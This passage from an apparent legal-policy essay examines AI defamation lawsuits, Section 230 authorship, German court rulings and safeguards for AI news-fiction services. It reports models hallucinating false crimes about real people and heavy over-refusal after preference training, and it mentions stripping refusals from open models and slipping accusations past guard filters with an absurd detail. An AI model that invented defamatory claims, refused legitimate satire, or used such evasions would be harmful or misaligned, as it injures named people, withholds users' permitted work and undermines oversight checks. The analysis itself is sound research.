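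The amended complaint adds statements from 2026, some of which the plaintiff says exaggerate his criminal record. The most important is from 15 June, more than a year after his first complaint, when an AI Overview allegedly repeated that he was serving a life sentence. If he can prove it, Google will find it hard to argue that nobody there knew the claim was false.

But Google's staff could have known that the claim was false without knowing that the model would repeat it. They might have fixed the answer to one question and missed another that produced the same error. That would look more like carelessness than malice, and carelessness isn't enough for Keene. The staff's actions after the apology will probably matter more than the apology.

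A complaint about fiction would need different contents. In version A, the user knows that Ellison took no bribe, and the company can see from the prompt that the user asked for an invented one, so telling them that the bribe is false adds nothing. They may not know that people in Pellbrook believe it. On the better reading of *Bindrim*, a writer's knowledge that a scene is invented doesn't by itself prove actual malice, so Ellison should explain in his letter that neighbours have taken the story as fact and, if possible, include their messages.

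### What accuracy warnings achieved in court

In *Walters*, Cason relied on OpenAI's warnings twice, first in finding that Riehl couldn't reasonably have taken the answer as fact, and again in finding that OpenAI had taken care to prevent harm. Warnings have helped Google less so far.

*Google* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Google argued in Keene's case that ordinary users wouldn't believe AI Overviews conveyed facts, because of the disclaimers. Durkin didn't accept this as a reason to end the case, because the two sides disagreed about whether a warning had appeared at all. Adams didn't weigh Google's warnings in Starbuck's case either, because the complaint didn't mention them and she couldn't tell what they said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. Google can raise them again when there is evidence on those points.

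Adams also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that the reader could understand its defamatory meaning. Google's warnings may therefore help it less in Delaware than OpenAI's helped in Georgia, even if Google can prove that everyone saw them. In Minnesota, Wolf River's cancelled contracts would count against any argument that users don't believe AI Overviews.

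A German court went further in June 2026, when the Munich Regional Court granted a temporary injunction against Google over AI Overviews that falsely linked two local publishers to scams. The summary cited a law firm's warning about a different company (UTS, 2026). The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier that year, but Google had not corrected the summary (ASIS International, 2026). The court did not accept the disclaimer about possible mistakes as a defence, and Google planned to appeal.

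Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes about these suits, thinks a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise it has a considerable risk of being wrong. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a list of his posts, includes that argument. For example, if a gossip tells Ellison's neighbours that she took a bribe and adds that he may have got it wrong, many will still think less of her. Volokh also quotes a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models.

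Inforrm (2026) similarly doubts that courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as AI improves and more people depend on it. This is a serious problem for the reasoning in *Walters*, where Cason asked what a reader who knew ChatGPT's failings would believe. A reader who has had a hundred correct answers may stop paying attention to the same warning.

For fiction, the most useful part of *Walters* is its focus on the person who received the text. The user in version A knows, even without a warning, that the bribe is invented, so he could not mistake it for a fact about Ellison. The company's position is therefore quite strong as long as he doesn't share the story.

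When a user posts the story on Facebook, it reaches a different audience, usually without the warning the company shows in its app. The reasoning that protected OpenAI does very little to protect that user.

### The person who posts it

Someone who repeats a defamatory statement can be liable for it, even if he didn't make it up. Benesch considers whether Riehl would have been liable if he had published ChatGPT's answer without confirming it, but leaves the question open. Satterfield (2026) asks the same question in the title of *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*, a November report on a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case over AI-generated content.

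A publisher who repeats a false answer about a private figure seems to be in a weak position. Riehl had the real complaint, and ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't open the document, so a reasonable journalist would have checked the answer against the complaint. If he had published the answer, the warnings that protected OpenAI would have counted against him, because they gave him notice that he needed to check.

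Public figures are in a worse position. Failing to check a story doesn't by itself prove actual malice, because the person who published it may have honestly believed it. Suppose a Pellbrook resident asks a chatbot about the audit, believes a false answer about a bribe and posts it. The chatbot's company points to its warnings and says he should have checked. He says he trusted the answer and had no doubts. If a court accepts both defenses, Ellison has been injured but can't successfully sue anyone.

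Courts can treat a deliberate effort to avoid the truth as evidence of recklessness, and a user who saw several warnings about a particular answer would struggle to show that he had no doubts. A producer who set up software to publish stories without anyone reading them first might also struggle. He could say that he had no doubts about the story on Ellison because he never saw it, but a court might reply that he arranged not to see it. American courts haven't tested this argument in cases on chatbots.

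In version A the gap nearly disappears. The user asked the model to include the bribe, so he can't claim that it misled him. If he posted the story as news, or knew that people in Pellbrook would believe it, he had the state of mind that the model lacked. If he sent it privately to a friend who knew it was invented, and the friend posted it without saying so, the friend may be the one who acted recklessly.

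When Starbuck sued Google, its spokesperson made a related point about factual answers, saying that a sufficiently creative user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That defense is weak against someone whose colleagues asked a neutral question, but much stronger in version A, where the user got exactly the accusation he had requested.

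Suing the user may be impractical because he is anonymous, lives abroad or has no money, while the company is easy to find and can pay. This explains why people prefer to sue companies, but it isn't evidence that the company was at fault.

### Other standards for version A

Volokh has proposed two kinds of liability for AI libel. Under notice-based liability, a company is responsible if it learns that its system is producing a particular false claim and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it. Under design-based liability, the company is responsible if it failed to build in a reasonable precaution. Under both, fault depends on what the company's staff did. Whether the company has immunity is a separate question.

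Notice-based liability suits a factual claim that the system keeps repeating, such as Keene's false life sentence. It would help Ellison less in version A. If she sent the company a letter about the story, it could stop its system from writing more bribery scenes about her, but it couldn't take the existing story off Facebook. The next user might also ask for a different crime, which her letter wouldn't have identified. A letter to the user who posted the story might achieve more. If the user learned that people believed the story and still left it up, that would be some evidence of recklessness.

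The company would also have to decide whether to trust the complaint. A politician could send the same letter about a bribe he really took. Ellison's letter is easy to assess because the user's prompt shows he wanted an invented bribe. But a company that received thousands of letters about factual answers might find it cheaper to block every answer mentioned in them.

Design-based liability raises the question of what a careful company would have done, which Walters failed to answer. Checking the story against the news wouldn't help in version A, where the user already knows that the bribe is false. A better precaution might be to open the story with a sentence saying that the councillor is real but the crime is invented. This would be easy to add, although a user determined to fool people could delete it.

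Design-based liability would still be hard for Ellison to establish, because a careless design is negligence and she has to prove actual malice. She would need something closer to proof that the company's staff knew their product was producing believable false accusations and deliberately left it that way. The contractor wouldn't have this problem if he is a private figure.

Under product liability, a court treats the AI system as a product and decides whether it was defective. The court can hold the manufacturer responsible without proof that any particular employee was careless. Benesch suggests this approach as an alternative where a defamation claim is hard to prove. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge let most of a suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the company behind Character.AI,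 a chatbot service. The case concerns what counts as a design defect in an AI product. The ruling shows that judges may be willing to treat chatbots as products, but the injury was a death, not damage to somebody's reputation.

Version A fits product liability badly. A user who asks for a story about a bribe and receives a good one would not call the product defective. Ellison could argue that it was defective because it had no safeguard for the people in its stories, but a court might suspect her of relabeling her libel claim to avoid the actual malice rule. The Supreme Court stopped Falwell from doing that with a claim for emotional distress, and it would probably be just as wary of a product claim that depends on what readers think of a councillor.

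The Munich injunction suggests that courts could instead stop the falsehood without first settling who is to blame for it. German courts can generally order someone to stop making an unlawful statement without finding negligence or malice. Such an order would suit someone like Ellison, who may want her neighbours to stop reading the story more than she wants money. American courts are much more reluctant to issue these orders, particularly before trial.

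European data-protection law also avoids the question of fault. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, gives people the right to make an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them, and Britain has kept a similar right. Ellison wouldn't have to show malice or negligence, or that anyone had believed the story. The right covers only living people, so companies like the Munich publishers can't use it.

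It fits version B best, where the model answered a factual request by attributing another Ellison's conviction to her. Even there, an engineer can't just correct a line, because the model doesn't store her biography in one place. The company might have to filter what the model writes about her, and a filter can miss the same error in different words.

In version A it isn't clear what a correction would be. "Mara Ellison had taken the money" is false about the real councillor, but it accurately records what happens in the story. The GDPR also requires member states to make exceptions, where necessary, for artistic and literary expression. Those exceptions would probably protect an obvious short story better than a fake arrest report. Even if Ellison persuaded the AI company to delete its copy, the one her neighbours were reading would still be on Facebook, and she would have to make a separate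 request about it.

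## Section 230 and who counts as the author

Even if Ellison can prove that her neighbours believed the story and that somebody was at fault, an online company in the United States may still defeat her claim by showing that somebody else provided the words. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". If a Pellbrook resident posts a lie about her on Facebook, she can sue the resident but not Facebook. Section 230 would not protect a newspaper that printed the same lie as a reader's letter.

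An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Since partial responsibility is enough, one text can have several providers. A company that helps write a false post is also a provider, and Ellison could sue both the company and the person who started the post.

Almost every website helps its users create content, so courts have to decide which kinds of help make the site an author too. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asks whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content illegal. In 2008 it applied this material-contribution test to Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect the site from a housing-discrimination claim over its use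 of those questions, but did protect it for what users typed in an open comments box.

In a libel case, the illegal part is the false accusation. A service that only corrected the spelling in a post accusing Ellison of bribery would keep its Section 230 protection, but one that added the accusation would lose it. Generative AI is harder to classify because it writes every word but may have got the accusation from someone else.

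### The case for treating the company as the author

Unlike a search engine, a language model mostly composes new sentences. Somebody must be responsible for them, and the company arguably is, because it built and runs the model. It doesn't have to be the only author, because responsibility "in part" is enough. If this is right, the text didn't come from "another" provider, and Section 230 doesn't apply.

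Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, accepts this argument. He said in 2023 that if somebody challenges ChatGPT's own content as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark that February, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*. He suggested that the law does not protect a system when it writes poetry or polemics, because it is then doing more than selecting or digesting other people's content. But he was setting up a question about recommendations, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

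The easiest step to challenge is treating the model's words as the company's. Google trained its Gemini model and set limits on it, but can't predict each answer. Reason suggests that a chatbot could be a separate information content provider, which would make its words "another's" and leave Google protected. But nobody can collect damages from a chatbot. Volokh objects that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". His objection is strongest for version B, where no human wrote the accusation. In version C, Ellison could at least try to find the owner of the fake news site.

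### The case for treating the model as a neutral tool

The opposing argument starts from the fact that a model writes nothing about Ellison until somebody asks. Its output then depends on the prompt, the training text and any fetched articles, and most of that material comes from other people. Online services have also long been free to select and arrange other people's material. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a 2019 ruling that Section 230 covered Facebook's algorithms even when they suggested content from Hamas.

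The last step in the argument is that the tool works the same way for lawful and unlawful requests. A model writes a bribery scene about Ellison just as it writes one about an invented mayor, and the user's choice of a real name makes the scene defamatory. On this view, the company hasn't contributed materially to anything illegal.

Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending Section 230's protection as far as possible. By the following summer, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply it to generative AI, at least early in a case.

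The first step fails because novelists also learned their words from other people, yet they still wrote their own books. The neutral-tool argument is stronger when applied to the accusation instead of the wording. In version A, the user supplied the bribery accusation, so the company can fairly say that the harmful idea was his, but it can't say that about an extra crime the model added.

The argument fails in version B. The councillor and the other Ellison's conviction are both real, but only the system combined them into a false statement. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, concludes that the defence that chatbots merely "remix" existing information should fail if the falsehood existed nowhere before the chatbot published it. A court took a similar view in a case against LiveRamp, a company accused of compiling dossiers on people for sale. According to *A Massive Roundup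 of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), the court treated LiveRamp as the information content provider of the dossiers.

### Two rulings on the same day

On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court for northern California, decided two cases about fake investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The ads drew people into WhatsApp groups, where fraudsters persuaded them to buy nearly worthless Chinese shares. Some of the ads falsely showed real financial experts endorsing the groups.

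The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs, investors who had lost money, alleged that fraudsters had used Meta's advertising tools to make at least 86 versions of the ads featuring one Bank of America strategist. Two of the three tools chose formats and recombined material the advertiser had supplied. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and make new images.

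A Reuters journalist had tested that third tool by requesting an ad about earning 10% a week. It produced the requested line and added others, including one that promised income from a "proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had provided everything illegal. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this without a fraudster's prompt, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". He refused to dismiss the claims for negligence and for aiding fraud.

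The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were more like Ellison, because they were financial advisers whom the ads falsely depicted. Seeborg dismissed their complaint but let them amend it. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on Goldman's law blog, explains that the advisers had complained about Meta's algorithms spreading the ads, not about its AI writing them. Seeborg held that the fraudsters alone had chosen to misuse the advisers' likenesses, and that Meta's tools were "content neutral on their own".

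The two results differ because the plaintiffs alleged different things. No one established that AI wrote the ads in one case and people wrote them in the other. A person suing over a generated story would need to allege, and eventually prove, which words came from the company's model. The prompt and output logs would be the obvious evidence.

*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though. Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and his decision doesn't bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. He dismissed the case on 11 June, so no court found out what Advantage+ Creative had written for the fraudsters. The investors had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to create the false statements. But that argument made it a case about false statements that led people to buy shares, and a federal securities law bars class actions of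 that kind under state law. Another ruling in July applied the same reasoning to two similar suits.

The advisers' amended complaint may not answer the question either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* that the advisers dropped their claims about the ads and now say the impersonation happened in encrypted WhatsApp chats. In May, Meta called that concession "fatal" and asked the judge to end the case for good.

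The securities law wouldn't obstruct a libel suit, but calling the company an author has a drawback for the plaintiff there too, because the company could claim free-speech protection for its own words. Crowell & Moring discuss this trade-off in a follow-up to their guide. That protection would matter little to Ellison, who has to prove actual malice anyway.

*Bouck* is also relevant to a producer who publishes stories without reading them. Meta said that software reviewed its ads, so it didn't know what was in them. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) criticises that reasoning for penalising a company that has automated review instead of none. Seeborg also relied on the ads being ridiculous at first glance, because they promised enormous returns for nothing. A story about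 a councillor taking a bribe isn't ridiculous, so a producer could more easily say that a quick check would have missed the problem.

### Appeals and bills since then

In August 2026 Crowell & Moring still wrote that courts had not settled whether Section 230 protects generative AI output. Appeals courts have been narrowing the law in other ways. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit ruled, in litigation against social media companies, that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't give a company immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that this removes the law's main benefit, which was to end bad cases as early as possible. The ruling would probably help Ellison even if she eventually lost, since a company facing years of expense has more reason to take a story down.

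Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it. The U.S. Congress' *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Lindsey Graham introduced that December with nine other senators, would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. A broader Senate bill on AI contains the same repeal, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Repeal would expose Facebook to claims over everything its users write, far more than Ellison would need to sue an AI company over its own output.

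A narrower bill would make platforms remove deepfakes of people who hadn't licensed them. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill might help Ellison against a video, but probably not against a written story. In November, some senators still hoped to pass online-safety measures through the annual defence bill, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026).

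### The planted arrest, quoted, paraphrased and dramatised

Suppose that in version C the fake site's sentence is "Police arrested Councillor Mara Ellison on Monday for taking a bribe."

If the system prints that sentence word for word, the company has a good claim to immunity, even though a language model did the copying. The fake site provided the information, and choosing which article to show is the sort of selection Section 230 has long covered.

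Now suppose the model rewords the site's accusation as "Officers took Mara Ellison into custody on Monday over a bribe." Goldman's blog suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model writes, which would leave the company open to liability. But under the material-contribution test, the company could argue that the site had already made the accusation and the new wording made it no worse. *Bouck* doesn't settle this, because Meta's tool had allegedly added false promises of its own. The company's argument seems right for a faithful paraphrase, but it would fail if the site had said only that police were questioning Ellison and the model changed that to an arrest.

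The third possibility is the scene that begins "Mara Ellison had taken the money." The site reported an arrest for bribery, but the narrator states as fact that she did it. This is a more serious claim than the report of an arrest, because people are sometimes arrested for things they didn't do. If the model also wrote a confession or named the sum, those details came from no source. The company would have little protection for them, though it might keep some for the arrest itself. Invented details such as rain on the windows would also be the company's creation, but they harm nobody's reputation.

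Fiction nearly always adds something, so fiction about live news will tend to fall in this last group. The additions weaken the company's immunity, but they can also help it argue that the story doesn't state facts, and it could win the case on that point even if it loses on authorship. For example, a scene full of private thoughts that no reporter could have known looks more like fiction than a bare report of an arrest does.

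### Dividing the responsibility

The owner of the fake site wrote the accusation, so he would have no defence under Section 230 if Ellison could find him and sue. Sites that copied his report may be safer, because the law also protects users of online services, and courts have applied this to people who pass on someone else's words online. A site that copied the sentence exactly could claim protection, but one that replaced "questioned" with "arrested" would be responsible for the change.

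The same rule could help the user who posts the story, because he can argue that another provider supplied the words. That argument shouldn't work in version A, because he asked for a story with the bribe in it and is at least partly responsible for creating it. In version C he asked only for the council news, so his argument is much better. It would not cover anything he added himself, such as a caption about Ellison confessing.

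The story service wrote the fixed part of the prompt and chose which sites the system could fetch articles from. Fetching from an obscure site is still a choice among other people's material, even if it may be careless. The instructions matter more. "Write a short scene from today's council news" is fairly neutral, but "end every story with an arrest" contributes directly to the accusation. Crowell & Moring advise companies to avoid prompts and default settings that steer the output based on its content.

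It is harder to say whether the model's developer counts as an author. Its model generated the words, but if the developer only sells the story service access to the model, it may know nothing about Pellbrook or the service's instructions. It could argue that it supplied a general tool and that the service is the author. Under the phrase "in whole or in part," a court could hold both responsible, and a developer that runs its own story app has no separate service to blame. In version C, the service seems the better party to sue, because it could have limited the sites or checked the stories.

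The platform that hosts the finished video has the strongest protection of the five. American courts have held since the 1990s that a complaint doesn't remove this protection, so Ellison's letter to YouTube might get the video taken down but wouldn't make YouTube liable for leaving it up. *Suddeth* suggests that recommending the video wouldn't make YouTube liable either. But the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, ruled in 2024 that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a child. If Pellbrook were in Pennsylvania, Ellison could argue that recommending the video was YouTube's own act. Any platform would also risk liability by adding an AI-written summary that repeated the accusation, since those words would be its own.

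### Google's own statements in Munich

Germany has no Section 230, but its courts draw a similar distinction between direct interferers, who make an unlawful statement or adopt it as their own, and indirect interferers, who help to spread somebody else's. The courts treat ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, and a search engine has to act only once somebody notifies it of an obvious violation.

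The Munich Regional Court I (2026) put Google in the second group on 28 May, in the case of the two publishers that AI Overviews had falsely linked to scams. It first looked at how the overviews were written, which went well beyond listing links. In response to a search for the publisher's name and the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, they began with "Yes", organised the answer under their own headings and advised readers what to do.

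The court gave most weight to the fact that the overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the dubious companies the AI named. Google could have discovered this by comparing the overview with its sources.

The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. The judges also worried that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a company harmed by a less obvious falsehood might have no remedy against anyone. Volokh raises a similar objection to immunity for AI libel.

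Google argued that German law treats search engines leniently because people would be overwhelmed by information without them. The court replied that ordinary links already solve that problem and nobody needs an AI summary to use the internet. It also rejected the argument that users can check the links, because a summary reads as a complete answer and would be much less useful if people had to verify it. Google therefore couldn't use the European exemption for companies that merely host other people's content.

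The publishers failed to block a claim that they sold subscriptions unethically, because neither overview contained it. PPC Land explains that the court wouldn't prohibit something readers might only infer. Fiction often leaves readers to infer what happened, so Ellison could have the same difficulty challenging a scene that showed only police at her door, without mentioning a bribe.

Much of the Munich reasoning fits version B, where comparing the story with its sources would expose the mistake. It fits version C less well, because the fake site did make the accusation and Ellison could, at least in theory, sue someone else. She would have to rely mainly on the first ground, that the system wrote the scene in its own words and structure. A German court would also have to consider the constitution's separate protection of art, which was no help in defending a search summary.

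Google's planned appeal could overturn this preliminary ruling, and not all German courts have taken the same approach. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) favors that view. The two rulings don't directly conflict because the claims were different, but they differ on what users think they are reading.

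Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, may address the issue through another case first. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that on 12 May a court in Hamm reached a result similar to Munich's under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

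## Safeguards and what they cost

A court can act on the Ellison story only after her neighbours have read it, but a company that runs a live-news fiction service can act as soon as its software fetches an article. These safeguards have rarely been tested on fiction, so the arguments for several of them are based on how the falsehoods arise rather than on measured results.

### Choosing sources, and waiting

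The simplest defence against planted news is to have the software fetch articles only from a list of trusted publishers, which wouldn't include the fake site that reported Ellison's arrest. The list doesn't stop the model from inventing a bribe at the user's request. It reduces hallucination slightly, since a model with good articles has less to guess.

Trusted publishers sometimes carry falsehoods too. Gemini's joke about Musk came from a national broadcaster's site, and the New York Times left an invented quotation attributed to Poilievre online for 17 days. Lists of trusted publishers also work worst in places like Pellbrook, which may have one newspaper or none. If the only person who attends council meetings writes a blog, the list excludes the town's best source along with the fake one.

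The service could also require independent sources for any accusation. Counting websites isn't enough, because five sites can copy one false report. The software would have to work out where each outlet got its information, and accept the arrest only if two outlets had each spoken to the police or one had linked to a police statement. It would then ignore a true exclusive until somebody confirmed it. That seems a small loss for a story generator, since people don't generally rely on one for breaking news.

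A delay gives people time to expose a false report, and some chatbots in Full Fact's tests gave corrected answers within days. But waiting 48 hours helps only if somebody checks the claim in that time and the software then searches again. A fake report about a town councillor could easily go unnoticed for a month.

Delay harms satirists the most, so the service could delay only new accusations. A resident could then publish a cartoon about the council on the night of the meeting, but a story about an arrest that one site reported on Tuesday would have to wait until Thursday.

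### People who need more protection

Private people, children, crime victims and defendants have more to lose from an invented scene than a national politician does, and fewer ways to respond to it. A service could refuse to use children and victims as characters, and include private people only if they agree. It could show a defendant in court but never committing the alleged crime, because the verdict isn't known while the trial is in the news.

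Such rules work against all three kinds of falsehood because they depend on who is in the story, not where the claim came from. Deciding who belongs in which group is difficult, though. Articles often omit a person's age, and a witness can become a defendant within a day. Leaving out a name may not be enough to conceal someone's identity. The contractor in the Pellbrook audit is a private person, but anyone who knows which firm won the contract will recognise him.

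Extending the same protection to Ellison would be a mistake because she holds public office. A service that refused to joke about her would shield officials from ridicule that the law has long allowed. A narrower rule for officials would permit jokes but restrict believable stories about crimes they didn't commit.

A name filter is a much cruder safeguard, because it stops a system from writing any name on a list, whatever the sentence says. In late 2024 ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood, the Australian mayor it had falsely accused of bribery. The filter blocks true statements along with false ones, and it affects everybody who shares the name. It would also miss a person who appears under an altered name, such as "Maria Elliott", or only by description, such as "the councillor who signed the contract".

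### Changing names and details

Disguise works only if the remaining details don't identify the person. If a story is based on a councillor named Mara Ellison, for example, the service could give the draft to a second model with a search engine and ask who the character is. If the model identifies Ellison, the writer has to change more, such as the town, the office or the kind of dispute. The service should also search for the invented name, because it may belong to somebody. A newspaper that thought it had made up the name Artemus Jones lost a libel case to a real Artemus Jones.

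This safeguard suits requests for fiction. In versions B and C, the user asked for the actual council news, so a disguised story wouldn't be what they wanted. Satire of a named official also loses its point if nobody can tell who the target is.

Another option is to keep Ellison in the story and give the crime to an invented character, such as a clerk who pockets the envelope while Ellison chairs the meeting. But Pellbrook presumably has a real clerk, who might object to the portrayal.

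### A fact record kept apart from the plot

Before the model writes anything, the software can make two lists. The first, a fact record, contains what the sources support, such as Ellison's office and the audit. Each entry has a source, a date and enough detail to distinguish her from other people called Ellison. The second contains the events the user wants invented.

When the draft is finished, the software looks up each statement about a real person in the record. If a statement is on neither list, the model added it without being asked. This makes the record the best protection against hallucination. In version B, the bribe is on neither list, so the software removes it. In version A, the bribe is on the plot list, so the software keeps it and flags it for a label. The record doesn't help with version C because it already contains the fake arrest.

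Implications are harder to check than explicit claims. "Ellison shut the drawer as the auditors walked in" doesn't accuse her of anything, but readers will guess that she is hiding something. A check strict enough to remove that sentence would probably also remove harmless invented details, such as rain on the windows, leaving little more than reported facts and dialogue.

### What models refuse to write

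In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the rules it publishes for its models, OpenAI (2025) aimed to meet the needs of users and developers and to prevent serious harm "to users or others". These aims conflict in Version A, because the user wants the bribe and the harm falls on Ellison, who would be one of the "others". The aims are too general to settle which should take priority.

Some developers also test how their models treat private people. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a family of open models built mainly by Swiss public institutions. The testers tried to make the models hallucinate a lawsuit and write biographies that were accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about that person's life. They worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and chose Serbian because it has relatively little training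 material.

The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. Results for the biographies varied widely by language and name. Most attempts ended in a refusal, and the remaining answers either included disclaimers or couldn't reasonably be connected with a real person. This is encouraging for version B, although Xu and colleagues give no counts. The Serbian result is worrying for small-language communities, which are also likely to have fewer news sources to correct a mistake. The tests are weak evidence about version A, because a model that rejects a false lawsuit in a factual conversation might still write one into a story on request.

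Models can also become too cautious. The same report includes results from an over-refusal benchmark, which measures how often a model refuses requests that only look dangerous. The larger Apertus model refused 2.9% of the hard prompts after its first round of training on example answers, and 67.6% after later training on preferred answers. For the smaller model, the figure rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues regard only the trend as meaningful. The prompts weren't about news fiction, but a model this wary could well refuse harmless satire, as ChatGPT did with one of Rettberg's pictures.

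A determined user can also get around refusals. Anyone who accepts the licence terms can download Apertus, and people can remove the refusals from an open model. The Apertus testers did this to see what malicious users could get from it.

### Checking for accusations before release

In the last check before publication, a second model reads the finished story for claims that a real person did something criminal or disgraceful, and sends any it finds to a human reviewer. The check applies to all three kinds of falsehood, because a false claim reads the same whether it was requested, hallucinated or planted.

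*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark of how well models do this kind of work. Models read 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with a list of rules, and had to identify which rules the chatbot had broken. The easiest rules stood alone, harder ones had exceptions and extra conditions, and the hardest used invented legal terms that the model had to learn from the prompt.

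GPT-5.5, the best model overall, named the exact set of broken rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels. This standard is demanding because a typical case has about six broken rules and a single mistake counts as failure. If a model could miss one rule and wrongly add another in a typical case and still pass, GPT-5.5's scores would be 89.9%, 81.9% and 60.2%. Developers have since released stronger models.

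Thirty of the benchmark's 300 scenarios concern defamation. In one, a user wants a realistic but comic press release about a politician's scandalous behaviour. Others involve a roast of a public figure and a police-blotter post that names uncharged suspects. The scores above cover all ten subject areas, so they may be too high or too low for defamation. All the people are fictional, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would recognise a real councillor under another name. It also has no human score for comparison, and professional moderators might find the hardest rules difficult too.

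The mistakes are more useful than the scores for designing a filter. GPT-5.5 often matched words without checking who had made a claim or whether the speaker had denied it. In one conversation, it flagged the chatbot for suggesting that AI could be a co-author, when the chatbot had explained that most academic guidelines don't allow this. A filter with this weakness might flag the sentence "Nobody has accused Mara Ellison of taking a bribe" and block a disclaimer that readers need.

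Models also applied exceptions too readily, after seeing one phrase that seemed to fit. A rule that allows obvious satire is one such exception, so a user might get a believable accusation past the filter by adding one absurd detail.

Asking a guard model narrower questions helps it judge more accurately. When Zhang and colleagues had one open guard model judge a single rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already gathered, its exact score on the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This takes more computing because the model reads the conversation once for every rule, but a fiction service may need only a few questions, such as whether the story shows a real person committing a crime.

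Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when harmful stories are rare. Suppose a service generates 10,000 stories and 2% contain a harmful accusation. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. These figures are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful accusation | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No harmful accusation | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
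| All stories | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

Of the 484 flags, 190 are correct, or about 39%. If the service automatically blocks every flagged story, it blocks more harmless stories than harmful ones. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each flag, the review takes about 40 hours.

The false alarms probably wouldn't be spread evenly. Satire is full of real names and absurd crimes, so a filter is more likely to flag it than a story about a flower show. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 harmless stories are satire and the filter flags 150 of them, while the other 144 false alarms are spread over the remaining 9,300 stories. The false alarm rate would be 30% for satire and about 1.5% for everything else, but the service could truthfully report an overall rate of 3%. A company would have to measure satire separately to find out how often its filter wrongly flags it.

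What the service does after flagging a story matters as much as the rate. A satirist loses little if the service adds a notice, more if the story waits two days for a reviewer, and the whole story if the service deletes it. Making the filter less sensitive would spare some satire, but more than ten harmful stories would get through, probably quiet, plausible ones like the story about Ellison and the drawer.

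### Formats and labels

A service can refuse to make fiction look like news. It could leave out datelines, "breaking news" banners, synthetic newsreaders and the logos of real outlets, and reject titles such as "Councillor Mara Ellison ARRESTED". This reduces harm most when users have asked the service to invent the events. It also makes hallucinated or planted claims less convincing, but doesn't remove them.

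The rule would have prevented "Stop the madness", which worked because it looked like a news report. A service could make an exception for parody with a prominent label, but someone would have to decide what counts as parody. Users can get around the rule by pasting the story under their own headline, so platforms would have to deal with formats too.

A label has to be inside the work to stay with a clip. It could be the first sentence of a written story or a line that a podcast narrator repeats. In a video, it could be a caption that stays on screen throughout, so that even a short clip includes it. Somebody can still crop out the caption or retype the story without the label. Information stored in the file is less intrusive, but it is lost when somebody films the screen.

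The wording should identify what is invented, such as the bribe and the arrest in version A, because readers can't learn much from an AI label about which parts are true.

Precise labels can make planted news more believable. In version C, the fact record lists the false arrest as true, so the software might write, "The audit and the arrest are real; the dialogue is invented." That is worse than a vague disclaimer because the service would be confirming that the arrest happened.

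### YouTube's rules for finished videos

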